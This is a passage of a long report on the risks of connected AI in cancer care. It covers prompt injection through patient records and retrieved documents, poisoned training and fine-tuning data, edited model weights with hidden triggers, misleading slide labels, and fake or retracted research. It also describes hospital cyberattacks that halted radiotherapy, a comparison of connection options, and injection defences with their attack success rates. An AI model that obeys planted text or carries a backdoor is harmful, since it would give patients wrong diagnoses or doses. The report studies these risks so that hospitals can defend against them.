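An attacker needs less control over the person's computer to plant text in a record or a stored document. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested both methods on an application that writes medical reports, using five models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The attacker could write in one of the record's free-text fields or in the reference material the system retrieves, but couldn't touch the model or the server. Attacks through the record succeeded 42% of the time, and attacks through the reference material succeeded 31% of the time. After a redesign gave each agent fewer tools and less data, those rates fell to 25% and 10%.

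Of the 35 attacks that still worked after the redesign, 32 changed the diagnosis in the report. The redesign stopped nearly all attempts to steal data or misuse tools, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. But an agent that can write a diagnosis can also write a wrong one, and an agent that can recommend drugs can also recommend the wrong drug.

### Tampering with the model itself

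Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, and nobody can check it all. Alber and colleagues at New York University simulated an attack that planted medical misinformation in the Pile, a widely used training collection. According to NYU Langone, they found a significantly greater risk of harmful medical answers when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the data, or one word in 100,000. In a collection of 100 billion words, that is a million words.

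The attacker only has to put false articles online before the developer's software collects them. Standard medical tests didn't detect the poisoned models. The result shows that false text making up 0.001% of the training data measurably increases the risk, not that it ruins a model. It is also hard to predict whether a web page will end up in a particular company's training data. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on current flagship models because only the companies can train those from the beginning.

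A hospital or supplier may also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used notes from real patients to compare poisoned fine-tuning with malicious instructions in the prompt. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and several open models, including Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4 normally recommended a dangerous drug combination for 0.5% of patients. This rose to 80.6% with malicious instructions and 77.1% after poisoned fine-tuning.

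The damage barely showed on ordinary medical exam questions. GPT-4o scored 80.2% on one well-known test after fine-tuning on the poisoned drug examples and 80.8% after fine-tuning on clean ones, so a hospital that tests a model only on exam questions could approve a sabotaged one. The attacker needs control over the instructions or over a large share of the fine-tuning examples, and so would probably be an insider or a supplier. The newer models were no safer, since Llama 3.3 was easier to corrupt than the Llama 2 models, but the study didn't test any model as recent as GPT-5.

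Someone with the model file can skip the training and edit the model directly. The 2024 study *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* inserted false medical facts into a model by changing only 1.1% of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and left its other abilities intact. This matters for hospitals that want to keep patient data in-house, because they usually download an open model from a public site. Goh and colleagues warn that such a model could contain a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, and that further safety training may not remove the trigger.

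### False information without an attacker

Pathologists often write on glass slides with a pen, for example to mark the tumour or note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues checked slides at five German institutions and found pen marks on 18.1% of them, about two-thirds of which included readable text. They then gave Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o slides with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels. With wrong labels, all three models got every answer wrong. The models also mostly named the wrong cancer when a prostate slide carried the logo of an invented ovarian cancer centre. Telling the models to look only at the tissue made no significant difference.

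No one in that scenario means harm. A pathologist may reuse a slide with an old note on it, or a technician may scan the wrong side of a label. Güler and colleagues list similar accidents that could affect any image, such as leftover text on a teaching slide or a descriptive file name from an earlier report.

Published research can also be false. In 2024, scientists invented an eye disease called bixonimania and posted two made-up studies about it. According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, they also invented the authors and named the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" among the funders. Even so, Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity all treated the disease as real. ChatGPT said it was probably made up, but a few days later said it was real.

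Human authors made the same mistake. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake studies in a paper in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, an AI that searched for a second source would have found one in a peer-reviewed journal. The fake studies mentioned the Fellowship of the Ring, but a serious fraud wouldn't include such obvious clues.

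Fraudulent research has already influenced which drugs cancer patients were given. In 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University reported that gene activity in a tumour could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work. Duke then used the method to choose drugs for patients in clinical trials. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two statisticians at MD Anderson, found that some gene lists were off by one row and that some labels for drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells were swapped. *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in 2011, and in 2015 federal investigators found that Potti had falsified data.

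A retraction doesn't reach every copy of a paper. A model trained on the paper keeps what it learned from it and from the many later articles that cited it approvingly. A PDF in a hospital's document library also stays unchanged unless someone checks the library against a list of retractions. Live search can help because databases such as PubMed label retracted papers, but only if the software passes the label to the model.

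Honest research also goes out of date. Many doctors once expected that a higher radiation dose would help patients with locally advanced lung cancer. The American trial RTOG 0617 compared 74 Gy with the standard 60 Gy. Results published in 2015 showed median survival of 20.3 months with the higher dose and 28.7 months with the lower one. A system that relied on older papers might recommend the more harmful dose and cite real studies to support it. The colorectal cancer system with last year's guidelines had the same weakness.

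### Values that change meaning between systems

A correct value can be misread when it moves from one system to another. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar that matters for patients whose chemotherapy includes steroids. American laboratories report it as a percentage and European ones in millimoles per mole, so 6.5 and 48 are the same result. The abbreviation "OD" means "once daily" in Britain and "right eye" in North America. Dates can also be misread. A blood test dated 03/04/2026 was taken on 3 April if the record is British and on 4 March if it is American, so software that checks whether a creatinine value is recent could accept an old one.

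Facts also get lost when one system summarises a record for another. Artsi and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency department visits. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors, while 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a planning agent that reads only the summary can't consider a pacemaker that the summary doesn't mention.

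The clearest example of how badly such a transfer can go involved no AI. In January 2006, the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow gave a radiation overdose to Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old with a brain tumour. The official investigation for Scottish ministers, *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment at the Beatson Oncology Centre, Glasgow in January 2006*, traced the overdose to a number whose meaning had changed.

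A linear accelerator's setting, in monitor units, determines how much radiation it delivers. At the Beatson, staff used to take the setting for a dose of 1 Gy from the planning system, write it on a paper form and scale it up by hand to the dose for one session. After an upgrade in 2005, the software could calculate the setting for the whole session and send it to the machine electronically. But staff kept using the paper form for a few complicated treatments, including hers. The planner copied the already scaled setting onto the form, and staff then scaled it up again.

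Each session therefore gave her about 2.9 Gy instead of 1.75. After 19 sessions she had received about 55 Gy, whereas the plan was 35 Gy over 20 sessions. She died later that year, but that alone doesn't prove the overdose killed her.

Nobody at the Beatson entered an impossible value, and the software worked as its makers intended. An AI agent that copies numbers between systems could make the same mistake after any update that changes what a number means, and could repeat it much faster, for every patient whose plan goes through the same step.

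### How realistic is a deliberate attack?

None of these attack papers describes a confirmed case of a prompt injection or poisoned model harming a patient. In December 2024, Clusmann and colleagues wrote that deliberate attacks on image-reading models were still hypothetical because no such model was licensed as a medical device. Hospitals use more AI now, but the experiments still mostly involve chatbots and research prototypes, and none tested an attack on an agent that plans radiotherapy.

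Success rates are also much lower in some broader tests of AI agents. *INFUSE* (2026) found that indirect prompt injection worked in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for a small Gemini model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. These weren't medical tasks, and agents that send emails or edit files have different weak points from a model that reads scans.

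Even a 0.5% success rate isn't negligible if someone can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success. Competitors could see what happened and adjust their attack, whereas someone who hides text in a referral letter usually gets one attempt and never sees the result.

Planted text might more plausibly be used for commercial gain than to harm a patient or extort a hospital. A company could use hidden text or fake articles to get its product recommended slightly more often to thousands of patients, and nobody would notice anything unusual about any one of them. Someone who can alter hospital records can already hurt a patient without AI by changing a recorded dose or allergy, and criminals who want money have an easier method in ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays. For systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing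 Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes injection as often more pressing than poisoned training data. That seems right, because adding a sentence to a document takes far less planning than getting false articles into a future model's training data.

For now, a hospital has more reason to worry about accidental errors, such as old values, wrong labels and misread units, than about attacks. The Glasgow accident shows that this type of error can reach a patient. The same software weakness often allows both accidents and attacks, because a model that doesn't check labels will use a wrong one whether someone entered it by mistake or on purpose.

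### What still gets into a system without internet access

Taking a planning AI off the internet closes fewer of these routes than one might expect:

| Route | Still open without internet access? |
|---|---|
| Hidden or stray text in scans, slides and referral letters | Yes, they still arrive on CDs, on paper or through the hospital network |
| Altered scans and laboratory values | Yes, if someone gets into the hospital network |
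| Poisoned training data | Yes, the damage is already in the model when the hospital installs it |
| A tampered model file | Yes, at installation and with every update |
| False, retracted or outdated documents | Yes, if they are in the stored library |
| Units, dates and settings that change meaning | Yes |
| Malicious live web pages | No |
| Browser code that rewrites messages to a remote model | No, though malware inside the hospital could do something similar |

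Isolation makes an attacker's job harder. Without a connection, a hidden instruction can't make the model send patient data to an outside server, and the attacker can't watch the results and try again. A stored library also gives the hospital a fixed set of documents to review, whereas a web page can change after the review but before the model reads it.

But an offline system doesn't receive corrections automatically either. If a hospital had saved the *Cureus* paper on bixonimania before the journal retracted it, the system would keep citing it until someone removed the file.

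## What happens when a connected system goes down

A connection can also harm patients by failing. Radiotherapy is especially vulnerable because even a working linear accelerator usually can't treat anyone until another computer sends it a plan.

### Why the machine stops

In most departments, the computer connected to the treatment machine runs the record system. Before each session, it sends the machine the patient's settings, such as the beam angles and the amount of radiation. Afterwards, the machine sends back a record of what it delivered, and the record system adds the session to the patient's total. The system often holds appointments and phone numbers too. When it goes down, staff may not know who is due today, or whether a throat cancer patient has had 19 sessions or 20.

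When ransomware hits a hospital, the IT department often shuts down healthy systems too, because ransomware can spread from computer to computer. The department then has to check each system before switching it back on, which can take months.

Drug treatment depends on the network only as far as the hospital has computerised it. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on Ireland's public health service in May 2021. Every public radiotherapy department stopped, but most chemotherapy continued because Ireland hadn't yet introduced electronic prescribing nationally.

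### Attacks since 2019

*The Impact of a Cyberattack at a Radiation Oncology Department* (Oliver, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) describes a virus that infected the network of Health Sciences North, a hospital in Sudbury, Canada, in January 2019. Antivirus software didn't yet recognise the virus, and the record system, which ran on the hospital's own servers, was down for four days. Two groups of staff independently worked out how many fractions each patient had received, one from printed schedules and doctors' lists, and the other from log files that the treatment machines had saved on an uninfected drive. After comparing the results, the department gave 69 fractions without the record system, and no patient got an extra one by mistake.

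In October 2020, malware got into the University of Vermont Medical Center's network after an employee on holiday opened a personal email on a work laptop and later connected the laptop to the hospital. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $40–50 million. Getting all the treatment machines working with a new record system took 22 days, according to *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* (Pinkham, Sala and colleagues, 2021). When staff finally recovered the old records, they found that three patients had received one fraction too many or too few.

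In April 2021 someone used stolen login details to break into the cloud service of Elekta, a Swedish company that makes treatment machines and the record system Mosaiq. Elekta cut off access to keep the malware from reaching its customers. One of them was Yale New Haven Health, whose own network, planning software and machines were unharmed. Yale Daily News reported a six-day pause in treatment for about 200 patients and said the shutdown also affected 170 other American hospitals and health systems. Siochi and colleagues count just over 40 health systems, perhaps because one system can own many hospitals.

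Yale's recovery took longer than six days. Pinkham and colleagues describe what is clearly the same case without naming the hospital. Elekta promised to restore the service on the fifth day, then said it would need at least another week, so the hospital built its own server. It moved its machines onto the server between day 13 and day 20, and some patients waited more than two weeks. The hospital couldn't get at its data when it needed it, but the data had survived almost intact, since Elekta later supplied a list of delivered doses that was current to within three minutes of the attack.

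The Irish attack the following month began with an Excel file attached to a fraudulent email. The attackers sent the email on 16 March, and the health service discovered the attack on 14 May. The attack interrupted radiotherapy for 513 patients. Staff appealed through the national media for patients to phone in, asked them how many fractions they had received, and searched confidential waste bins for printouts. The attackers eventually released the decryption keys for free, according to an overview by ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society, but full recovery still took months.

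Patients in Dublin with fast-growing cancers were back on treatment within three working days. Cork was much slower. *Days and Gray* (Joyce, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports that 101 patients there had an average gap of 16 days, and that the department's systems came back after 21 days. Flavin and colleagues give somewhat shorter gaps for Cork and say that all five public centres were treating again by 30 May, 16 days after the attack. Centres probably restarted some treatments before all their systems were working.

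In March 2023, ransomware took down all the virtual servers at Hospital Clínic de Barcelona. The treatment machines worked but couldn't run offline, so every radiotherapy patient had to go to a neighbouring hospital and get a new plan. The department needed 12 days to resume basic operations. That October, an attack stopped radiotherapy at the cancer centre in Windsor, Ontario, for six weeks, and patients had to travel two to four hours to other centres.

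The most recent case is the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, where computers and phones began to fail on 21 November 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reports that the hospital suspended radiotherapy and cancelled the following Monday's chemotherapy. Investigators were looking at whether the attackers got in through an IT supplier reportedly compromised months earlier. As of 25 November, nobody could say when normal treatment would resume.

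An ordinary IT failure can stop treatment, as a cyberattack can. In January 2025, one stopped all radiotherapy at Cliniques Universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels for about two days, according to ESTRO's *When an IT Breakdown Mimics a Cyberattack*. Staff could still contact patients because they had saved backup files after reading about the Irish attack. Some records of treatment sessions were missing when the system came back.

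### What a gap in treatment costs

A gap matters because the surviving tumour cells keep dividing. In some cancers they start to multiply faster about four weeks into treatment, so part of each later dose only cancels out new growth. Doctors estimate the loss with the biologically effective dose (BED), which makes it possible to compare courses that differ in fraction size and length:

BED = *n* × *d* × (1 + *d* ÷ (α/β)) − *K* × (*T* − 28)

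Here *n* is the number of fractions, *d* is the dose in each, and *T* is the length of the course in days. *K* is the BED that regrowth cancels each day after day 28. The ratio α/β, in grays, describes how sensitive a tissue is to fraction size. It is usually about 10 for tumours and 3 for healthy tissue that shows damage late, so larger fractions harm healthy tissue disproportionately.

For the throat cancer patient's 70 Gy in 35 fractions, the first part of the formula gives 35 × 2 × (1 + 2 ÷ 10) = 84 Gy. A course that starts on a Monday and skips weekends lasts 46 days, which allows 18 days of regrowth even if nothing goes wrong. If *K* is 0.8 Gy a day, that regrowth offsets 18 × 0.8 = 14.4 Gy, leaving 69.6 Gy.

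Suppose an outage makes the course finish 12 days late, which is how long the Barcelona shutdown lasted. The patient still gets all 35 fractions, but the BED falls by another 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 Gy, to 60 Gy. One 2 Gy fraction adds 2.4 Gy of BED, so the delay cancels the effect of four fractions.

The main British guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Management of unscheduled radiotherapy treatment interruptions*, sets *K* slightly higher, at 0.9, in a consultation draft of its next edition. For the same course, α/β and 28 days, the loss is then 10.8 Gy, or four and a half fractions. With either value, the tumour loses about 14–16% of its planned BED.

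The effect on the chance of cure is less certain. According to the draft, one uncompensated day can lower the chance of controlling some tumours by 1.0–1.4 percentage points. Twelve such days would lower it by 12–17 points if the loss grew in proportion, which it may not. Studies of one-week delays found relative losses of 3% to 25%, with a median of 14%. The formula is also very sensitive to α/β, according to the draft, and estimates of α/β vary widely.

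Adding four fractions at the end isn't an easy remedy. They would raise the BED to healthy tissue by about 11% and, if given once a day, would prolong the course further. It is better to catch up by treating at weekends or twice a day, with at least six hours between sessions. That becomes difficult when the gap comes late. The draft works through the case of a patient who misses the whole seventh and final week:

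| How the patient gets the last five fractions | Delay | BED lost to the tumour | Extra BED to healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Gy each, Monday to Friday of the next week | 7 days | 6.3 Gy | None |
| 2 Gy each, Saturday to Wednesday | 5 days | 4.5 Gy | None |
| 2 Gy each: two on Saturday, one on Sunday, two on Monday | 3 days | 2.7 Gy | None |
| 2.62 Gy each, Saturday to Wednesday | 5 days | None | 6.7% |

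Joyce and colleagues calculated that the treatment gaps at Cork would have reduced patients' BED by 8.46 Gy on average, and that faster schedules and extra fractions recovered 2.9 Gy of this, about a third. With the throat patient's values, a 16-day delay would reduce BED by 13–14 Gy. The Cork average is probably lower because many of those patients had slower-growing cancers. Nobody yet knows how many cancers will return because of the Irish attack, and Flavin and colleagues point out that these formulas were never designed for such long gaps.

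The type of cancer therefore determines who should be treated first. The draft gives top priority to fast-growing cancers that doctors are trying to cure, including those of the head and neck, cervix and lung. At least 95% of these patients should finish treatment no more than two days late. Treatment for most breast and prostate cancers can be delayed somewhat longer, and treatment to relieve symptoms can usually wait longer still.

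### Stolen records

Attackers often copy patient data before they encrypt it, which gives them a second way to demand money. Restoring a hospital's servers from a backup doesn't undo the theft. Attackers can also steal data without interrupting care. In the same week as the Guadeloupe attack, a group threatened to publish medical records that it said came from Bordeaux University Hospital. Treatment there continued normally, and the hospital hadn't confirmed the theft. Yale found no sign that the Elekta attackers had leaked its patients' data, and it was still unclear whether the attackers in Guadeloupe had taken any.

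### What keeps treatment going

A hospital first needs a local copy of each patient's plan, delivered doses and phone number. An ordinary backup may not be enough, because the IT department can block access to it, along with everything else, until it has checked for malware. At the University of California, Los Angeles, a program copies new treatment records every ten minutes to a separate server in another data centre. Every night it also lists the patients under treatment and the number of fractions they have had. Pijanowski, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool*, report that the program also found 322 plans missing from the backup because of human error. Without it, the hospital might not have discovered those omissions until an attack.

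The Los Angeles program doesn't work with Mosaiq, the record system that Sudbury, Vermont and Yale all lost. *A practical cyberattack contingency plan for radiation oncology* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes saving the essential data to a secure server every day and using them to set up a second record system. This restores more of the normal safety checks but takes longer and needs the manufacturer's help. Cheaper measures are also worth having, such as a printed weekly list or a card on which patients record their own fractions.

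The copies are of little use unless the **machine can run offline**. Some linear accelerators have a "file mode" that loads a plan from a local file. Yale began using it two days after the Elekta shutdown, with a paper chart and a checklist for each patient. Other machines can run without the network only in service mode, which is meant for engineers and bypasses several safety checks. Siochi and colleagues advise against treating patients in service mode unless there is no alternative. They want manufacturers to support offline treatment properly, including an emergency login that works without the network, and cloud-based record systems to have a local fallback.

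Staff also have to practise. Sudbury now tests its offline procedures every year and after every major software upgrade, and stores the instructions outside the hospital network. During the attack in Vermont, nobody could open the department's checklists and procedures because they were on shared drives.

Sending patients elsewhere works best if the other hospital has a matching machine. Yale began transferring patients to such a hospital nearby two days after the shutdown, though staff still had to recalculate and check the plans. In Cork, the 44 patients who moved to a private hospital each needed a new scan and a new plan, and waited an average of 4.8 days between the scan and their first session there. Ireland could arrange this quickly because it already had an agreement with private hospitals from the COVID-19 pandemic. Sudbury rejected a transfer because the nearest cancer centre was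 too far away.

### What an AI planning service adds

Losing an AI planner disrupts treatment less suddenly than losing the record system. A clinic that uses the Radiation Planning Assistant, for example, downloads each finished plan, so patients in the middle of a course can continue if the service fails. New patients can't start, and nobody can get a revised plan. Pinkham and colleagues describe a small department where this happened with ordinary planning software in March 2021. About 20 current patients resumed after two days, but the new patients, fewer than ten, had to wait two weeks. Treating the new patients even then depended on beam data for the machine that a physicist had recently saved offline, which allowed the manufacturer to set up a temporary planning system.

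An attack can also increase the demand for plans just when the planner is unavailable. Every patient who moved from Hospital Clínic in Barcelona needed a new plan. If the neighbouring hospital relies on the same AI service and that service is down, neither hospital can produce plans quickly. A backup agreement is therefore more useful if the partner uses a different supplier. Running the AI inside the hospital removes the dependence on a remote company, but a local planner can still go down with the hospital's other systems. Sudbury could still use its planning software during the attack, while Ireland's public radiotherapy departments lost access to theirs.

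A clinic depends most on the AI when it has too few people to do the work themselves. Suppose a clinic uses an AI service to plan treatment for ten new patients a week, and its only planner can make four plans a week by hand. After two weeks without the service, 12 patients are waiting. A well-staffed hospital could ask its planners to work longer hours, but this clinic may have chosen the AI because it couldn't hire more planners. Remote planners might not help either, since the same network failure can cut them off.

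Such a clinic needs to keep enough manual skill to treat its most urgent patients. The planner could occasionally plan by hand, even when the AI would be faster, and keep a few simple techniques ready. During its outage, Sudbury treated emergency patients with plain rectangular beams that a doctor positioned at the machine. These are too crude for the throat cancer patient, who would need a transfer if the outage lasted more than a day or two.

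The AI can cause a further problem after the outage ends. If a restored record is missing some treatment sessions, as in Brussels, the AI may underestimate how much radiation the patient has received and plan too much for the remaining sessions. Before using the record system again, Sudbury's staff entered every treatment from the outage by hand, and a second therapist checked the entries. A hospital should do the same before it reconnects an AI planner.

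## Choosing how much to connect

A hospital can choose from several levels of connection between a sealed-off AI and one that searches the web and edits patient records. The table lists six options, roughly from least to most exposed:

| Option | What it gains | What it exposes | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, no outside link | Patient data stay in the hospital, and a supplier's outage has no effect | Knowledge goes out of date, and local files may still contain false text | The hospital's IT staff |
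| Local model with a reviewed snapshot | Guidelines as of the last renewal, with passages a doctor can check | Mistakes in the copy, and anything that has changed since | IT staff, plus the doctors or pharmacists who review each copy |
| Live queries to a few approved databases | The latest entries, such as which trials are open | The contents of each query, and any false entry in a database | The database owners, while the hospital maintains the list |
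| Remote model that receives patient data | A stronger model, or a whole planning service, without new hardware | Patient data, and dependence on the supplier | The supplier |
| Open web search | Findings that no database lists yet | The model, to anyone who can publish a web page | Nobody checks the content as a whole |
| Agent that can change records or send plans | Less copying and manual work | Records and plans, because a wrong answer becomes a wrong action | The hospital and the makers of its software |

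The last option concerns what the system can do, while the others concern what it reads and where it runs. An agent can change records without any outside link, and a chatbot that searches the web may be unable to change anything. The riskiest system can both search the web and change records.

### The six options in practice

University Hospital Bonn in Germany uses the first option for radiology reports and similar text. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a single server that ran the open model DeepSeek-R1. A firewall blocks outgoing traffic except to a few fixed addresses inside the hospital, such as the staff login system. Automatic tests check that the block still works, and the software shuts down if a forbidden route opens.

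The system is now an official service at a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. It needed approval from the board, the works council and the officers for data protection, information security and compliance. Nowak and colleagues warn that local hosting isn't secure by itself, because a downloaded model or software component may contain malicious code. Isolation also doesn't prevent medical errors. In a one-week trial, 3 of the 16 radiologists who used the model to draft conclusions reported at least one critical error.

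Small local models need much less equipment. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran two of them on an ordinary laptop for 17 patients in Mainz, Germany, without giving the models any guideline text. Members of the tumour board saw a possible danger to the patient in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other. But in one case, a model flagged a scan finding that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation.

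A stored guideline can make a local model much more accurate. In *Open-source offline-deployable retrieval-augmented large language model for assisting pancreatic cancer staging*, a local model correctly staged 59% of 100 simulated cases without the Japanese guideline and 87% with it. GPT-4o mini, running in the cloud, improved from 61% to 90%. The guideline therefore affected accuracy far more than where the model ran.

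*An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* describes GatorOnco, an example of the second option. GatorOnco combines a small model, further trained on the University of Florida's patient records, with dated copies of the American guidelines. Five of the university's oncologists graded plans for 79 patients without knowing who had written them. GatorOnco's plans scored 4.09 out of 5 for correctness, and the doctors' own plans scored 4.11. The result might not hold at another hospital, and the developers still call the system a prototype.

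The same source can often be used as either a snapshot or a live database. NICE, which publishes clinical guidelines for England, lets software query them directly, but *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) used a copy from 16 July 2025.

OncoBrain, a planning assistant tested in *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026), comes close to the third option. It asks the doctor for missing details, then cites sources from a short list that includes guidelines, the FDA's drug database, PubMed and the mutation database CIViC. Including PubMed makes the list less restrictive than it sounds, because PubMed covers thousands of journals, some of which occasionally publish false studies.

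The Radiation Planning Assistant is an example of the fourth option, because clinics send scans to MD Anderson's servers and get plans back. The agents tested in Curitiba had open web search, but they were research systems working on past cases.

An AI agent that adjusts treatment plans itself can run entirely inside the hospital. In *Large Language Model Agents for Automated Radiotherapy Planning*, Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2025) used local models to adjust plans in Eclipse for 18 past prostate cancer patients. The larger model's final plans scored 16.4% higher than those of a model about a ninth its size, so hardware that can only run a smaller model can lower the quality of plans.

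A hospital may also have more connections than it knows about. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a survey of 250 American health care leaders, 72% of whom said that AI tools went into use without formal IT approval at least occasionally.

### Rules that limit the damage

The first rule is to give the system the fewest permissions it needs. An agent planning the throat cancer patient's radiotherapy has to read the scan, outlines and prescription, and change the optimiser's settings, but it doesn't need to edit the prescription, open other patients' records or send email. At Duke, Yang and colleagues limited their agent to the kinds of changes that human planners routinely make. Goh and colleagues also want a separate check to block any action outside the permitted list, so that safety doesn't depend on the model keeping to that list.

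It also helps to keep the part that reads untrusted text apart from the part that can act. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to do this. In one of them, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. In another, it uses two models, which could work like this for a carboplatin dose:

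1. The first model, which never sees the patient's referral letter, decides to get the creatinine value and its date, run the dose calculator and show the result to a pharmacist.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns only a number and a date.
3. Ordinary software checks that both are in the right format and plausible, then passes them to the calculator.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the patient's record to a stranger, the instruction fails because the model that reads the letter can't send email and the model that chooses the actions never sees the instruction. But the hidden text could still make the model that reads the letter report a creatinine of 1.0 instead of 2.0, and the calculator would then suggest 575 mg instead of 350 mg. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the general point that an injection can't add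 an action to such a system but can make an answer wrong, and the system then uses that answer.

Queries that leave the hospital shouldn't identify the patient. A drug lookup may need to include the patient's colon cancer and BRAF mutation, but not their name or date of birth. Having ordinary software build the query from fixed fields is safer than letting a model write it, because the model might include the name. The hospital described in *Real-Time Medical Record Quality Control System (MRQCS)* removes identifying details even before text reaches its local models. Removing these details works less well for rare diseases, since an unusual cancer and an age may be enough to identify someone.

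The system should log every source it uses. Dhiman and colleagues stored each guideline passage with its page and recommendation number, which makes them quick to check. If the log also records the version and date, a hospital can find every patient whose recommendation relied on a paper that a journal later retracted. But logs also contain private data, and Bonn's data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, which is shorter than the throat cancer patient's seven-week course of treatment. The hospital should therefore keep the list of sources in the patient's treatment record, not only in the chat history.

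Finally, a person should approve anything the AI sends out. Brinsa describes an AI note-taker that joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital in September 2024 through the calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. Nobody had hacked anything, and a request for approval before sending would probably have prevented the leak.

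Approval works only if the reviewer is paying attention and can see what matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so a system should ask only about actions with real consequences. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer can't catch a hidden instruction if the screen shows only the visible text.

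### How well defences against prompt injection work

Developers have built many defences against prompt injection, but the strongest ones tend to make the agent much less useful. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, tested eight of them on simulated office, customer-service and programming tasks. The attacker could rewrite the malicious text up to 12 times. These are some of the results for an agent that handles everyday apps such as email and payments:

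| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks | Score on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | Another model looks for injected instructions and removes them | 35.4% | 78.0% |
| Spotlighting | The software marks outside text as data | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| DRIFT | Rules limit the agent's actions, and the software isolates injected text | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | The agent writes a program for the task before it reads outside text | 0% | 33.7% |

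CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent then did poorly on its intended work. The 0% attack success rate somewhat overstates CaMeL's protection, because the test was limited in how it could deliver the malicious text to CaMeL.

Attacks that changed a detail of an action the agent was already going to take, such as the amount of a payment, worked more often than attacks that added a new action. In treatment planning, the equivalent would be a changed dose in an otherwise normal plan, which is what a hospital most needs to prevent.

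Tests of this kind can also miss whole types of attack. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine widely used test sets by features such as whether the user can see the malicious text and whether it takes effect only under some condition. They found that 13% of the possible pairs of features appeared in none of the nine sets. When they generated variants of 40 existing cases, they found some successful attacks that the original cases hadn't revealed.

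A defence can look perfect when it is tested only against fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter stopped all the fixed attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the model's score on normal tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. That model is a year old, and newer ones may resist better.

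In the most relevant test for cancer care, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026, *The Model Knows Better*) added false passages to patient cases in medical questions and gave them to single models and to teams of agents. Without a defence, the attacks changed 22–61% of correct answers to the attacker's choice. Teams did no better overall, because every agent read the same false passage. The best existing defence still let 10–24% of attacks through. It caught direct instructions but often missed notes that sounded like a specialist's opinion.

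Sakib and colleagues' own defence separates a patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements about them, such as diagnoses and recommendations. Another model then checks each judgement against the findings and removes any that the findings don't support. This reduced the attack success rate to 4–7%, but attackers who could see the answers and rewrite their text still succeeded in 27–35% of cases. The defence doesn't check the findings themselves, so it wouldn't detect a false creatinine value.

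The defence can also remove true information. On an especially hard set of questions, adding a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. The checker tends to delete what it can't confirm from its own knowledge. That could be a serious problem for a connected system, because the main reason to connect it is to give the model information it lacks.

### Training on several hospitals' data

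A hospital may want a model that has learned from more patients than it treats itself. Federated learning makes this possible without collecting all the records in one place:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients.
3. The hospitals send back the model's changed weights, but not the records.
4. The server averages the weights, usually giving hospitals with more patients more influence, and sends out the new model for another round.

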